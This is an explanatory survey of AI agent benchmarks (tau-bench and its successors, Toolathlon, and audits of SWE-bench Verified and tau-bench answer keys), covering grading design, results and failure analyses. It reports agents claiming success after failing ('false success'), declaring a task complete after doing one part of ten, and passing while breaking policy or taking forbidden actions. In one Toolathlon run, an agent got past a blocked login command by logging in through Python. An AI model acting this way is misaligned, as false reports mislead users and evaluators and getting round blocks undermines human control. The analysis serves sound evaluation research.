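The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a model works in languages other than Python or on projects that last for days. Only three of its tasks have an estimated time above four hours. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers more of both, with 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages. Its median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% even though the grader gives partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because they were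 difficult for current models, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of larger changes from that of unfamiliar projects or other languages.

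## Tau-bench: serving a simulated customer under a written policy

Unlike the model in SWE-bench, the agent in tau-bench can ask the customer what they want. It often has to, because the customer may reveal this only gradually. Yao and colleagues built the benchmark at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents.

### The parts of a task

Each task has four parts:

- A database. The retail domain has 500 users, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly.
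- Tools. The agent uses them to read and change the database. Retail has seven tools for write actions, such as cancelling an order, and airline has six. There is also a calculator and a tool that transfers the customer to a human.
- A domain policy. The agent receives these rules before the conversation starts.
- A simulated user. In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer from an instruction that the agent can't see. It reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the conversation with a stop message.

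The software enforces some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, for example, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. A silver member who flies economy can check two bags for free and pays $50 for each extra one, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

The hidden instruction has to specify everything that could affect the final database. If it didn't name a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card on each run, and an agent that did everything right would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote it until they could find no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. Later reviewers still found unclear instructions and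 wrong answer keys.

### How the grader decides

The score for one conversation, called the reward, is the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first check, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the task requires. Because the grader multiplies the two, the agent must pass both and gets no partial credit.

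In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. Her instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. A good run goes like this:

1. The agent finds her account by her name and zip code, as the policy requires, and reads her order.
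2. It looks up the cheaper beds and chairs and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. Returning the bottle would save $54.04.
3. It explains that she can't do both, because the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and gives her the two sums.
4. She chooses the return. The agent lists the details and asks her to confirm.
5. She agrees, and the agent calls the return tool with the order, the bottle and her credit card.

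The return is the only write action in the correct answer. The grader also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Different runs would fare as follows:

| What the agent does | Database check | Facts check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both sums and returns the bottle to the credit card | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Does the same, but also looks up products nobody asked about | 1 | 1 | Pass |
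| Returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Returns the bottle but rounds the other sum to $42 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Gives both sums but exchanges the bed and the chair | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| Gives both sums but refunds a different payment method | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| Gives both sums and returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | Pass |

In other tasks, the agent has to refuse. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks in tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, into those that require a change and those that require a refusal. If the correct response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged, even an agent that does nothing can pass the database check.

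### Passes that break the policy

The last run in the table breaks the policy, which tells the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their checks and give the same example, a return without confirmation. They kept the simple checks because these are fast and objective, and were hard enough for the models of the time.

An agent that breaks a rule fails the task only if the breach leads to the wrong database or a missing fact. An agent that cancels a ticket against the policy will fail because the database will be wrong, but one that skips the identity check or invents a rule can still pass. Some later papers overlook this. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), for example, wrongly states that an agent that breaks any rule gets zero reward.

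Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They had GPT-5 check three models' conversations for six kinds of fault: forbidden actions, false statements about the policy, false statements about the data, claims that didn't match what the agent had done, misunderstandings of what the customer wanted, and unanswered questions. They then counted a pass only if GPT-5 found none.

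| Model | Retail score | Retail, faultless passes only | Airline score | Airline, faultless passes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes had at least one fault, depending on the model and domain. Counting only faultless passes also changes the ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on the normal score but falls behind it on this count.

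Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had marked as faulty and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts for each model. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but their check doesn't show how many faults GPT-5 missed. The count also treats all faults alike, so an agent loses the pass whether it ignores a minor question or carries out a forbidden refund.

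Other reviews apply rules that aren't in the policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full reward but lost points in the paper's own review because the agent didn't look up the reservation again after cancelling it. A second lookup may be good practice, but the original airline policy doesn't require it. Figures on hidden violations therefore depend on what the reviewer counts as a violation.

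In other runs, the agent fails the task but tells the customer that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success. The grader correctly fails these runs, but the score doesn't distinguish them from runs in which the agent admits that it couldn't help.

### GPT-4o's first results and its failures

GPT-4o scored highest in the original experiments, with 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched it in airline, at 34.7%, but scored only 44.2% in retail. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% in retail and 10.8% in airline. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these scores.

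Yao and colleagues reported an overall score of 48.2% for GPT-4o, the average of its retail and airline scores. Counting each task equally would raise it to 53.3%, because GPT-4o scored higher on retail, which has more than twice as many tasks.

To find out why GPT-4o failed, the researchers examined a separate retail run with one attempt per task. It passed 65.2% of the tasks and failed 40. They traced four of the failures to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instruction and the other 36 to the agent:

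- In 20 cases, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred one with a mains adapter, and the agent chose the wrong one from the stock.
- In nine cases, it made the wrong decision because it misunderstood or ignored a rule. One customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have put both items in one request. It exchanged the first on its own, and the second was then impossible.
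- In seven cases, it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted the address corrected on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one.

More than half of the failures happened because the agent couldn't find the right item, calculate a sum or keep track of the details, not because it misunderstood the policy.

### What happens without the policy

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again.

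| Model | Retail with policy | Retail without | Airline with policy | Airline without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points in retail but 22.4 in airline, about two-thirds of its initial airline score of 33.2%. (Its airline score in the main results is slightly higher, at 35.2%.) Yao and colleagues conclude that most retail successes come from using the tools with common sense, while the airline rules are too particular to guess.

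One airline customer, for example, wants to change the destination of a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to these tickets but lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. An agent without the policy would have no reason to know either rule. This customer booked 21 hours ago, so the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

Removing the retail policy didn't remove all of the retail rules, so the small loss doesn't show that those rules hardly matter. The exchange tool's description still limits the agent to one return or exchange per order and requires it to ask the customer to confirm. The tool also returns an error if the order hasn't been delivered. By contrast, according to the airline policy, the tools for changing flights and cancelling reservations don't check the rules. The reward also wouldn't show whether the agents stopped asking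 for confirmation.

Without the policy, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 1.2 points lower on airline tasks, probably because it could barely apply the rules even when it had them.

On this evidence, an airline score is a much better measure of rule-following than a retail score. A high retail score mainly shows that the agent can find the right records and carry out the whole request.

### Extra and missing write actions

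Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, looked at which actions separate successful runs from failed ones. They compared each run with a successful run on the same task and counted two differences. W is how many more or fewer write actions the run had, and R is the same for all other actions. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of success, p, depends on both:

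ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bW + cR

The odds of success are p / (1 − p). Each extra or missing write action multiplies the odds by e^b, and each extra or missing action of another kind multiplies them by e^c. A multiplier of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Retail, write actions | Retail, other actions | Airline, write actions | Airline, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
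| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose GPT-5 has a 75% chance of passing an airline task, which is odds of 3. One extra or missing write action multiplies the odds by 0.13, and its chance falls to 28%. One unnecessary look-up lowers it only to 74%. Across the three models, each difference in write actions cuts the odds by 55% to 92% in retail and by 87% to 96% in airline. (The paper's introduction gives these two ranges the wrong way round.)

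The link between write actions and failure is partly built into the benchmark. Only write actions can change the database that the grader checks, so a run with one write too many or too few will usually fail. Repeating a lookup doesn't change the database. Write actions would therefore correlate strongly with failure even if every mistake began earlier, for example when the agent misread an order.

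The regression also counts write actions regardless of what they do. An agent that cancels the wrong order makes the right number of write actions but still fails. The results show that the final changes decide the grade, but not that agents reason worse when making them.

Cuadron and colleagues' experiment with an added safeguard is better evidence that checking write actions helps. Before each write action, a second model reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the simulated customer to confirm the details. The system also shortens the conversation history. With these changes, Qwen3-Thinking's airline score rose from 49.3% to 63.3%, although GPT-5's retail score fell from 77.1% to 76.5%. The experiment changed several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to confirmation alone. But it suggests that asking for confirmation can help an agent pass, even though the grader doesn't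 check for it, because the customer gets a chance to correct the agent.

### Tau2-bench: a customer who also has tools

In the original benchmark, only the agent can act on the database, but a customer who calls technical support usually has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone's settings.

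Suppose a customer's mobile data doesn't work because the phone is in airplane mode. The agent can read the account and change the service, but it has no access to the phone. It has to ask the customer to check the status bar, work out the cause from the answer and explain what to change.

Barres and colleagues generated these tasks by combining small faults, each with a known repair, and chose 114 of the 2,285 that resulted. For these tasks, the grader checks that particular conditions hold at the end, such as that the phone has service, rather than comparing the whole database with one correct version.

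The researchers tested how much of the difficulty came from having to guide the customer. In one version, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools itself, including the customer's. When the agent had to guide the customer instead, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Both models also scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions from the agent and customer combined.

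The simulated customer may cause some failures. Annotators who reviewed tau2-bench conversations found customer mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom. The telecom figure comes from only three of 50 conversations, but it is too low to explain most of the 18-point drop. Yao and colleagues had earlier attributed only 2% of a sample of failed airline runs to the standard simulated customer. The two reviews are hard to reconcile, though they used different models and may have judged mistakes differently.

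Telecom was the hardest domain for GPT-4.1, which scored 34% there, compared with 56% in airline and 74% in retail. Strong models now have little difficulty with it. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

### Tau3-bench: banking documents and voice

Sierra released tau3-bench on March 18, 2026. It adds a banking domain and a voice test. Sierra said in its announcement that the release also corrects tasks in the three older domains.

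The banking domain, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single policy with 698 documents. The agent has to search them for the rules and for some of its tools, which it can use only after finding their names. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent must settle the dispute first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

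GPT-5.2 had the best result in the paper, 25.5%. Search was only part of the problem, because even when agents were given exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Without any documents, the average fell to about 2%, and two of the 97 tasks only check that the agent doesn't invent missing information. Common sense was enough for most of GPT-4o's successes in retail, but it solves almost none of the banking tasks.

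In the voice test, the agent has to listen and speak at the same time. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. But GPT-5 could reason at length before replying. Text models that don't reason this way solved about 54%, according to Sierra's announcement, so the best voice agent came close to them when the audio was clear. In May 2026, Victor Barres, who worked on both successors, wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to these text models in about eight months.

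### Why a score must name its version and domain

| Version | Release | Domains and tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | June 2024 | Retail (115), airline (50) | Original design |
| tau2-bench | June 2025 | Adds telecom (114) | The customer can use tools |
| tau3-bench | March 2026 | Adds banking (97) and a voice test | The agent must search documents or speak; corrected tasks |

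"Tau-bench" can refer to any of these. According to the wiki article *Τ bench*, the maintainers have marked the original code as outdated. The number of tasks has also changed slightly. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged copy of the benchmark, has 375 tasks, which leaves 114 for retail if the other domains are the same size as before.

The choice of domain can change a score more than the choice of model. *Tau2*, an implementation in the Inspect Evals collection that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, reports scores for GPT-5 of 58.0% in airline, 82.5% in retail and 93.9% in telecom. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 94.7% in telecom but 38.1% in banking. A developer that reports only the telecom score can make a model look far more dependable than its other results suggest.

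Scores in the same domain can also vary with the version of the tasks and the set-up. GPT-5 scored 45.3% in airline when Cuadron and colleagues ran the original tasks, almost 13 points below its result on the version in Inspect Evals. The set-ups also differed. Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and stopped each run after 30 turns, while Inspect Evals used GPT-4.1 and set no limit. In banking, scores also depend on how the agent searches the documents. Inspect Evals gives it a simple text search by default and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with the official leaderboard, where agents have more ways to search.

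## Toolathlon: completing workflows across many applications

In Toolathlon, unlike in tau-bench, an agent has to carry information between separate applications and gets no reply from the user after the initial request. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published the benchmark in October 2025.

### Applications, tools and starting states

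Toolathlon has 108 tasks and offers 604 tools from 32 applications. Li and colleagues count each MCP server as an application, so the list includes small utilities, such as a PDF reader, and large products, such as Google Calendar. The tasks fall into seven topics: research, campus, finance, technology, business, daily life and e-commerce. LLM Stats, however, describes the benchmark as covering ten tool-use scenarios.

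For each task, the researchers chose fewer than ten MCP servers and loaded every tool those servers offer. The agent therefore has about 70 of the 604 tools available on average, and up to 128, including many that it doesn't need.

In 72 tasks (67%), the agent starts with data that the researchers prepared, such as a course with dozens of students or a shop with hundreds of products. This starting state can make the same request easy or hard. For example, a figure is easier to find in a folder with one file than in a folder with ten files, only some of which are relevant.

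The scaffold is a simple loop with a limit of 100 turns. When a tool call fails, it shows the agent the error and lets it continue. It cuts off any tool output after 100,000 characters, though the agent can page through the rest. If the history grows too long, the scaffold keeps only the original request and a preview of the last ten turns, but the agent can still search the full history. The agent can also run Python code and search the web.

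### Real services and local copies

Some of the applications are the actual online services, and others run on the evaluator's own machines.

| Where it runs | Examples | What the agent's tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Google Calendar, Google Sheets, GitHub, Notion (shared notes and databases), Snowflake (a cloud database) | Read and change |
| Online | Google Maps, Yahoo Finance, YouTube, 12306 (Chinese train times) | Read only |
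| Local server | Poste.io (email), Canvas (university courses), WooCommerce (online shops), Kubernetes (managing programs across many computers) | Read and change |
| Local files | Word, Excel | Read and change |

Online services like Gmail already exist, but filling them with realistic data is difficult. To create a Gmail inbox with hundreds of emails from different senders, every team that ran the benchmark would have to register hundreds of Google accounts and reset the inbox before each run. Li and colleagues therefore replaced Gmail with Poste.io and Shopify with WooCommerce. They also run their own copy of Canvas so that they can create dozens of student accounts automatically.

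These local applications are complete products that people use outside the benchmark. The tau-bench databases, by contrast, exist only for the test.

### Grading a class's homework

In one task, the agent has to mark the second homework assignment for a programming course. The request says that students have emailed their Python files, and that each correct file gets 10 points and any other gets 0. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. Two files in the agent's folder contain the assignment's requirements and the students' Canvas IDs. A good run might go like this:

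1. The agent reads the requirements and the list of IDs.
2. It searches the inbox and finds every submission.
3. It compares the dates and keeps only the latest submission from each student.
4. It downloads the attachments and runs each program in the terminal.
5. It finds each student in Canvas and enters a 10 or a 0.
6. It declares the task complete.

Suppose 20 students have submitted homework. One of them, Ana, first sent a program that crashes and then sent a corrected one. If the grading script compares the marks in Canvas with the correct marks, different runs would fare as follows:

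| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs Ana's corrected program and enters all 20 marks correctly | Pass |
| Does the same, but runs several programs twice | Pass |
| Runs only Ana's first program and gives her 0 | Fail |
| Saves both of Ana's files under one name, so that the old one overwrites the new one | Fail |
| Overlooks one student's email and marks the other 19 correctly | Fail |
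| Works out all 20 marks but lists them in a message instead of entering them in Canvas | Fail |

No single step is difficult, but the agent has to get every student right. Even with 98% accuracy per student, it would complete the task in only about two-thirds of runs.

Claude 4 Sonnet made such an omission late in one run. The user asked it to find the best of ten saved versions of a model and upload it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also had to complete the model's description page with the model's results on 15 benchmarks.

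The folder contained no results, so the agent ran the evaluation script on each version. Three of the 15 benchmarks returned errors because the researchers had planted faults in the code, but the agent found a way to get those scores too. The terminal blocked the agent's login command, so it logged in through Python instead. Its first upload failed because the address lacked a username, so it looked up the username and added it.

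After 47 tool calls, the agent said it had completed the task, but it failed because it hadn't uploaded the images that the description page displays. They were in a folder called "figures", which appeared in the first list of files the agent requested. The task request never mentions the images, but the page is unfinished without them.

### Requests that leave out details

Li and colleagues deliberately made the requests short and vague, because people often write that way, but the user's intention still has to be clear from the data in the applications. In one task, the agent has to audit the security of a Kubernetes cluster and update the "Week3" sheet of a spreadsheet. The request doesn't describe the format, but the sheets for the first two weeks show it. In another, the user asks the agent to update a personal web page with newly accepted papers, and the agent has to find the right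 repository and work out which files to edit.

OpenAI removed unclear issues from SWE-bench Verified, whereas Toolathlon deliberately hides part of the specification where the agent can find it. Passing a Toolathlon task is therefore better evidence than passing a SWE-bench Verified task that the agent can work out what somebody wants, at least when the answer is in the files.

A recruitment task combines several of these gaps. The agent has to enter candidates from ten CVs in a Notion table and send a rejection email to anyone whose chosen job isn't open. The request doesn't specify where open jobs are listed. Claude 4 Sonnet found a second Notion table listing the number of vacancies for each job. It emailed the four candidates who had applied for jobs with no vacancies, and passed the task after 45 tool calls.

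### Scripts that check the final state

Many of the grading scripts compare the final state of the applications with a stored correct version. If the correct answer changes over time, as with train times or NVIDIA's largest shareholders, the script looks up the current answer and compares the agent's result with that.

A graduate student took four to six hours on average to write a script and prepare the starting data for each task, before further rounds of checking. This helps explain why the benchmark has only 108 tasks. Each task accounts for almost a full percentage point of the score.

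An agent gets credit only if its result passes the whole check. In a project-tracking task, Claude 4 Sonnet had to add new tasks from more than ten developers to a Notion page. The page ended up with 91 rows instead of 116, so the agent scored zero, the same as if it had done nothing.

### First results

Li and colleagues ran each model three times on all 108 tasks. The table shows some of the results from 2025.

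| Model | Average score (pass@1) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 18.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.9% | 27.3 |
| Grok 4 | 27.5% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 8.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best model with downloadable weights. Li and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, has older figures and lists Claude 4 Sonnet as the best model.

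These results are now history. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% on a revised version of the tasks.

The scores for individual topics are less reliable than the totals because each topic has between 10 and 19 tasks, judging by the published percentages. GPT-5's 12.1% in e-commerce, for example, comes from four successes in 33 runs. Li and colleagues describe Grok 4 as especially strong in technology, where it scored 43.9%, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 42.1% there, a difference of one run in 57.

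### Why the agents failed

Agents sometimes called a tool that didn't exist, either making up a name or getting a real one wrong. Li and colleagues think these errors probably lower scores, and the leading models rarely made them.

Much more often, the tool existed but returned an error, for instance because the agent had entered a wrong value. Models that got more of these errors didn't have clearly lower scores overall. An error message can help by showing the agent how the tool works. In the recruitment task, Claude 4 Sonnet's first attempts to delete an old entry and add a new one both failed, but it corrected both.

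For most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, because a difficult task can produce more errors and also be more likely to fail for other reasons.

Very long tool outputs, such as the full code of a web page or every record in a database, were another problem. They appeared in about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Again, the tasks themselves differ, but Li and colleagues note that many tasks with long outputs are logically simple, such as comparing prices. That makes it more likely that the amount of text was part of the problem.

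Agents also stopped before finishing. In one task, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse the most popular singles of the 1940s and create one sheet for each year. It completed 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task complete after 66 turns, although its standing instructions had warned that it couldn't continue after declaring this. It had 34 turns left, too few to repeat its work by hand nine times, but it could have written a program to process the remaining years together.

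Other agents worked to the end but didn't use all the resources available to them. In one task, the user asked the agent to find the licence of some datasets and update their Hugging Face pages. The connected Hugging Face tools couldn't make changes, so the user pointed to a file with an access token. DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the right licence but never wrote a program that used the token to update the pages, so they stayed unchanged.

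Newer models seem to fail in different ways. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which describes another benchmark of agents that use MCP servers, classifies about 6,900 failures by 20 models. Of these, 36.7% were failures to use tools properly. The rest came from misunderstanding the task, misjudging whether the agent had enough evidence, or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped too early at rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, but drew faulty conclusions at rates of 19.8% and 25.0%.

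These shares may not apply directly to Toolathlon, because MCP-Atlas grades the agent's written answer, where a faulty conclusion is more likely to show up. But the shares suggest that Toolathlon's examples from 2025, particularly those of agents giving up, are a poor guide to how current models fail.

### Whether length makes the tasks hard

Li and colleagues present Toolathlon as a test of long-horizon work, but their results only partly support the idea that its tasks are hard because they are long. For each task, they averaged the number of turns across all the models. They then split the tasks into three equal groups by that average and compared five models across the groups.

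Models generally scored lower on tasks that took more turns. But the middle and longest thirds of tasks were about equally difficult, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest third than on the middle one.

The simple formula for long tasks predicts a different result. If every turn carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model that completed 38.6% of 20-turn tasks would complete only 15% of 40-turn tasks.

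Li and colleagues suggest that agents may fail because they stop before looking at enough of the available information. The project-tracking run fits this explanation, because the agent didn't go through all the files and folders.

Measuring length by the number of turns may also have affected the result, because agents can stop well before they have done all the work a task requires. If most models give up on a demanding task after ten turns, it counts as a short task and makes the shorter groups look harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 8.3 turns probably reflects this kind of early stopping. The groups are also small, with 36 tasks each, so a difference of several points between groups could be due to chance.

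A fairer test would measure task length by the number of steps in a correct solution. Until someone runs that test, Toolathlon is good evidence about work that involves many applications and details, but weaker evidence about the effect of task length.

### Limits of the design

The researchers wrote the tasks with help from senior undergraduates in computer science. They took some from websites and based others on what they thought real users would need. They then added tasks for important applications they had neglected in the first round. Even so, research, campus and technology tasks make up 52 of the 108, judging by the published percentages. Uploading a trained model or auditing a Kubernetes cluster is ordinary work for a computer scientist, but not for most office workers.

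All-or-nothing grading suits work that is useless unless it is complete. A lecturer, for example, would not want an agent that gets one student's mark wrong. But this grading doesn't show how close an agent came. The agent that entered 91 of 116 rows and the one that analysed a single year out of ten both failed, though the first might have saved somebody time and the second had barely started.

Toolathlon's results are harder to reproduce because it depends on live services. Shareholders and train times change, so two models tested in different months may face slightly different tasks. Anthropic recorded the financial data at the time of its runs and used that fixed copy. It also found a few faulty grading scripts, including one whose expected answer refers to a code repository that has since been renamed.

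Some runs fail before the agent does anything. In the official results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the revised tasks, 11 of 324 runs produced no trajectory and were counted as failures. Anthropic says such runs explain why its own figure for the model, 79.9%, is higher than the official 76.2%.

The benchmark is also difficult to set up. According to the *Toolathlon* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool that runs benchmarks, installing it independently requires accounts and access tokens for the online services, as well as local copies of Canvas, the mail server, WooCommerce and Kubernetes. Li and colleagues offer a free public server that avoids this setup, but it handles only one evaluation at a time.

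Finally, the agent has no user to ask, and its standing instructions tell it to work alone without seeking confirmation. In the recruitment task, the agent was supposed to delete the old entries and send four rejection emails without anyone checking first, whereas a tau-bench agent has to ask for confirmation. At work, an agent that was unsure about a rejection should probably ask, but Toolathlon gives no credit for knowing when to ask.

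## What expert reviews of the tasks and answer keys found

A score on any of the four benchmarks is only as reliable as that benchmark's tasks and answer keys. All four teams had people check these before release, but their methods differed.

| | Who checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | At least three people per problem | Reviewed the problem, the solution and the grader, then judged a sample of a model's answers by hand |
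| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers per task | Rated the issue's clarity and the tests' fairness; one bad rating removed the task |
| tau-bench | The benchmark's makers | Ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined those it rarely solved |
| Toolathlon | Five or six of the paper's authors | Reviewed and revised every task, then cross-checked the whole set |

Later reviewers still found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench. The percentages of faulty tasks they reported aren't directly comparable, because some reviewers looked at every task and others looked only at tasks that a model had failed.

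### The SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tried to find out whether the tasks that models still failed were difficult or faulty. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If one of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

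The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 of the 138.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a particular implementation that the issue doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

All 82 faulty tasks had passed the 2024 review.

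One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, which includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user's example code marks the variable `a` as a string, and the user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String".

The developers added this feature with the help of a new function called `get_annotation`. Their tests import the function by that name, but the issue never mentions it. Suppose a model writes code that reads the type hints and draws the diagram correctly:

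- If it happens to put a function called `get_annotation` in the expected file, the tests can run.
- If it chooses another name or extends an existing function, the import fails. None of the tests in that file run, and the model gets no credit.

This task got past Jimenez and colleagues' filter for such names and then past three human reviewers.

A task with tests that are too wide comes from SymPy, the algebra project. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy this equation:

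xⁿ = a (mod p)

This means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function misses it. In the user's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. A model can fix this by adding a check for that case.

The developers' pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime, which is a larger job. For example, x² = 4 has two solutions when p is 7 (2 and 5), but four when p is 15 (2, 7, 8 and 13). One way to find all four is to solve the equation separately for 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15, and then combine the results.

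The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the model sees only the one about x = 0. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

### Why 59.4% is not the rate for all 500 tasks

The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests can cause that trouble, so the rate for the full benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

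The true figure could be higher than 16.4%, because the audit didn't include the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are unlikely to reject most correct solutions, unless o3 reproduced the developers' fixes from its training data.

The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. Models usually solve tasks with such tests, so those tasks are unlikely to be in the sample.

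A comparison group would have made the result more convincing. OpenAI could have given the same engineers some tasks that o3 solved every time, without telling them which were which. With six or more people looking for faults in each task, the engineers might have reported some in those tasks too. The second team's check reduces this risk but doesn't show how many faults the engineers would have found in an ordinary task.

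A model can sometimes solve a faulty task by guessing a function's name, though OpenAI describes such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which OpenAI treats as a sign that the model had seen the fixes in training.

Despite these limits, the Pylint and SymPy examples are clear errors that careful reviewers had missed. The 2024 reviewers read each task and tried to predict whether its tests would be fair, while the 2026 reviewers started from tasks that a strong model kept failing. Starting from failures is a more efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions.

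### Underspecified customers in tau-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every task in tau-bench, not just the difficult ones, so their figures apply to the whole benchmark.

Expert reviewers of tau-bench judged that the simulated customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks (62%) and 53 of the 115 retail tasks (46%). In one task, the customer is instructed to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the answer key accepts only one.

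Yao and colleagues had rewritten the instructions to prevent such ambiguity, but they could easily miss an ambiguous task in their trial runs. If the customer chooses each card half the time, a perfect agent passes half its runs, which looks like ordinary inconsistency in the agent.

This kind of fault especially lowers pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In the example with two cards, the perfect agent has a pass^1 of 50% but a pass^4 of about 6%. Some of the unreliability that tau-bench measures may therefore come from the simulated customer.

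Yao and colleagues acknowledged that typos and ambiguities could remain. They also warned that using a single GPT-4 Turbo agent to refine the instructions could have introduced a bias, because wording that was clear enough in conversations with that agent might cause problems with another.

### Answer keys that break the policy

Cuadron and colleagues also list corrections to the answer keys of 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks. In one airline task, the customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows the agent to compensate for a delay with a certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation, but the original answer key has the agent send a $150 certificate anyway.

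| What the agent does | With the original key | With the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the reservation and sends no certificate | Fail | Pass |
| Sends a $150 certificate against the policy | Pass | Fail |

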